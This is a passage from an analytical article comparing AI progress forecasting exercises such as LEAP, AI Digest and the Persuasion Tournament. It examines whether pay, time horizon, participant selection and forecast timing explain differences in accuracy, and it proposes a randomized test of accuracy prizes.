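| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Experts | The same | 2 to 3 years | Gave the same outcomes 24.6% |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Mostly followers of AI Digest | Leaderboard | About 1 year | FrontierMath: forecast 40%, actual 40.7%; revenue: $16 billion, actual $30.4 billion |
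| LEAP, late 2025 | Invited experts | $167 a survey, plus prizes | About 1 year | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard): forecast 14%, actual at least 33% |

Higher pay didn't coincide with smaller errors. If all 339 of LEAP's experts had answered one survey, their fees would have totaled about $56,500, or roughly $10,000 a question. AI Digest's participants, who competed for a place on a leaderboard, forecast benchmarks more accurately. But LEAP's result here comes from a single question covering 15 problems, which is too little to judge the whole panel on.

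The time until settlement doesn't explain much of the differences in accuracy either. Forecasts made about a year ahead include both the largest miss in the table and the closest hit. LEAP's long-range forecast of 33% for 2030 failed within weeks. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found no relationship between accuracy and the time from a question's closing to its settlement. Few of those questions had horizons longer than about two years, so the result isn't evidence about forecasts for 2040.

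Who took part matters more than the incentive, at least in the Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions for the same rewards, but the experts gave the AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability. Forecasters' backgrounds made less difference in LEAP, where computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy gave similar forecasts on most questions.

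Self-selection could explain AI Digest's good results, since half of its participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. If optimism were the reason, the most optimistic participants should have done best. Epoch AI found that participants who expected this milestone later scored slightly higher on the benchmark questions, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't rule out self-selection, because nearly everyone in the survey expected faster progress than the general public did.

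LEAP has a different selection problem. Staff at leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts it invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute gave their answers more weight to correct for this, which barely changed the results. But no adjustment can restore private information, and several panelists skip questions on which they have inside knowledge. One forecaster who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the Persuasion Tournament skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. These exercises therefore measure what outsiders could work out.

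The date of the forecast may matter as much as the forecaster. In AI Digest's survey, the median FrontierMath forecast went from too low to too high after o3 appeared, although the question and reward were the same. Similarly, superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament first put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing Minerva, which had already scored 50.3% and came out close to when those answers were due. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's 2021 contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

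Forecasters in 2025 had seen many more sudden jumps in benchmark scores than those in 2021, so the improvement between Hypermind's contest and AI Digest's survey could come from experience rather than incentives. It could also come from easier questions. AI Digest's participants forecast benchmarks well and revenue badly, even though the reward was the same and the time horizon was about the same.

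Steinhardt's second-year results were more mixed than the early misses that some readers treat as a general rule. His own forecasts and Metaculus's were close, and he concluded that experts had done fairly well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless cites his work as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated benchmark progress. The review makes a better point in calling for organisers to track how well calibrated machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets each are on questions with deadlines of six months to two years.

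Real-money markets are the hardest to compare. Asterisk's accuracy figures combine markets on many subjects, and the few dozen AI markets in its data are only about which laboratory will lead, not how much progress it will make.

None of the exercises in the table assigned rewards at random, so they can't separate the effect of pay from everything else that changed. The best evidence that accuracy rewards help comes from the 2021 reciprocal-scoring experiment, which assigned bonuses at random but didn't include AI questions. LEAP could run a similar test on AI questions with its 1,400 members of the public by offering accuracy prizes to a random half and only the flat fee to the rest. Both halves would face the same surprises from new models, so any lasting difference in accuracy would be much easier to attribute to the prizes.
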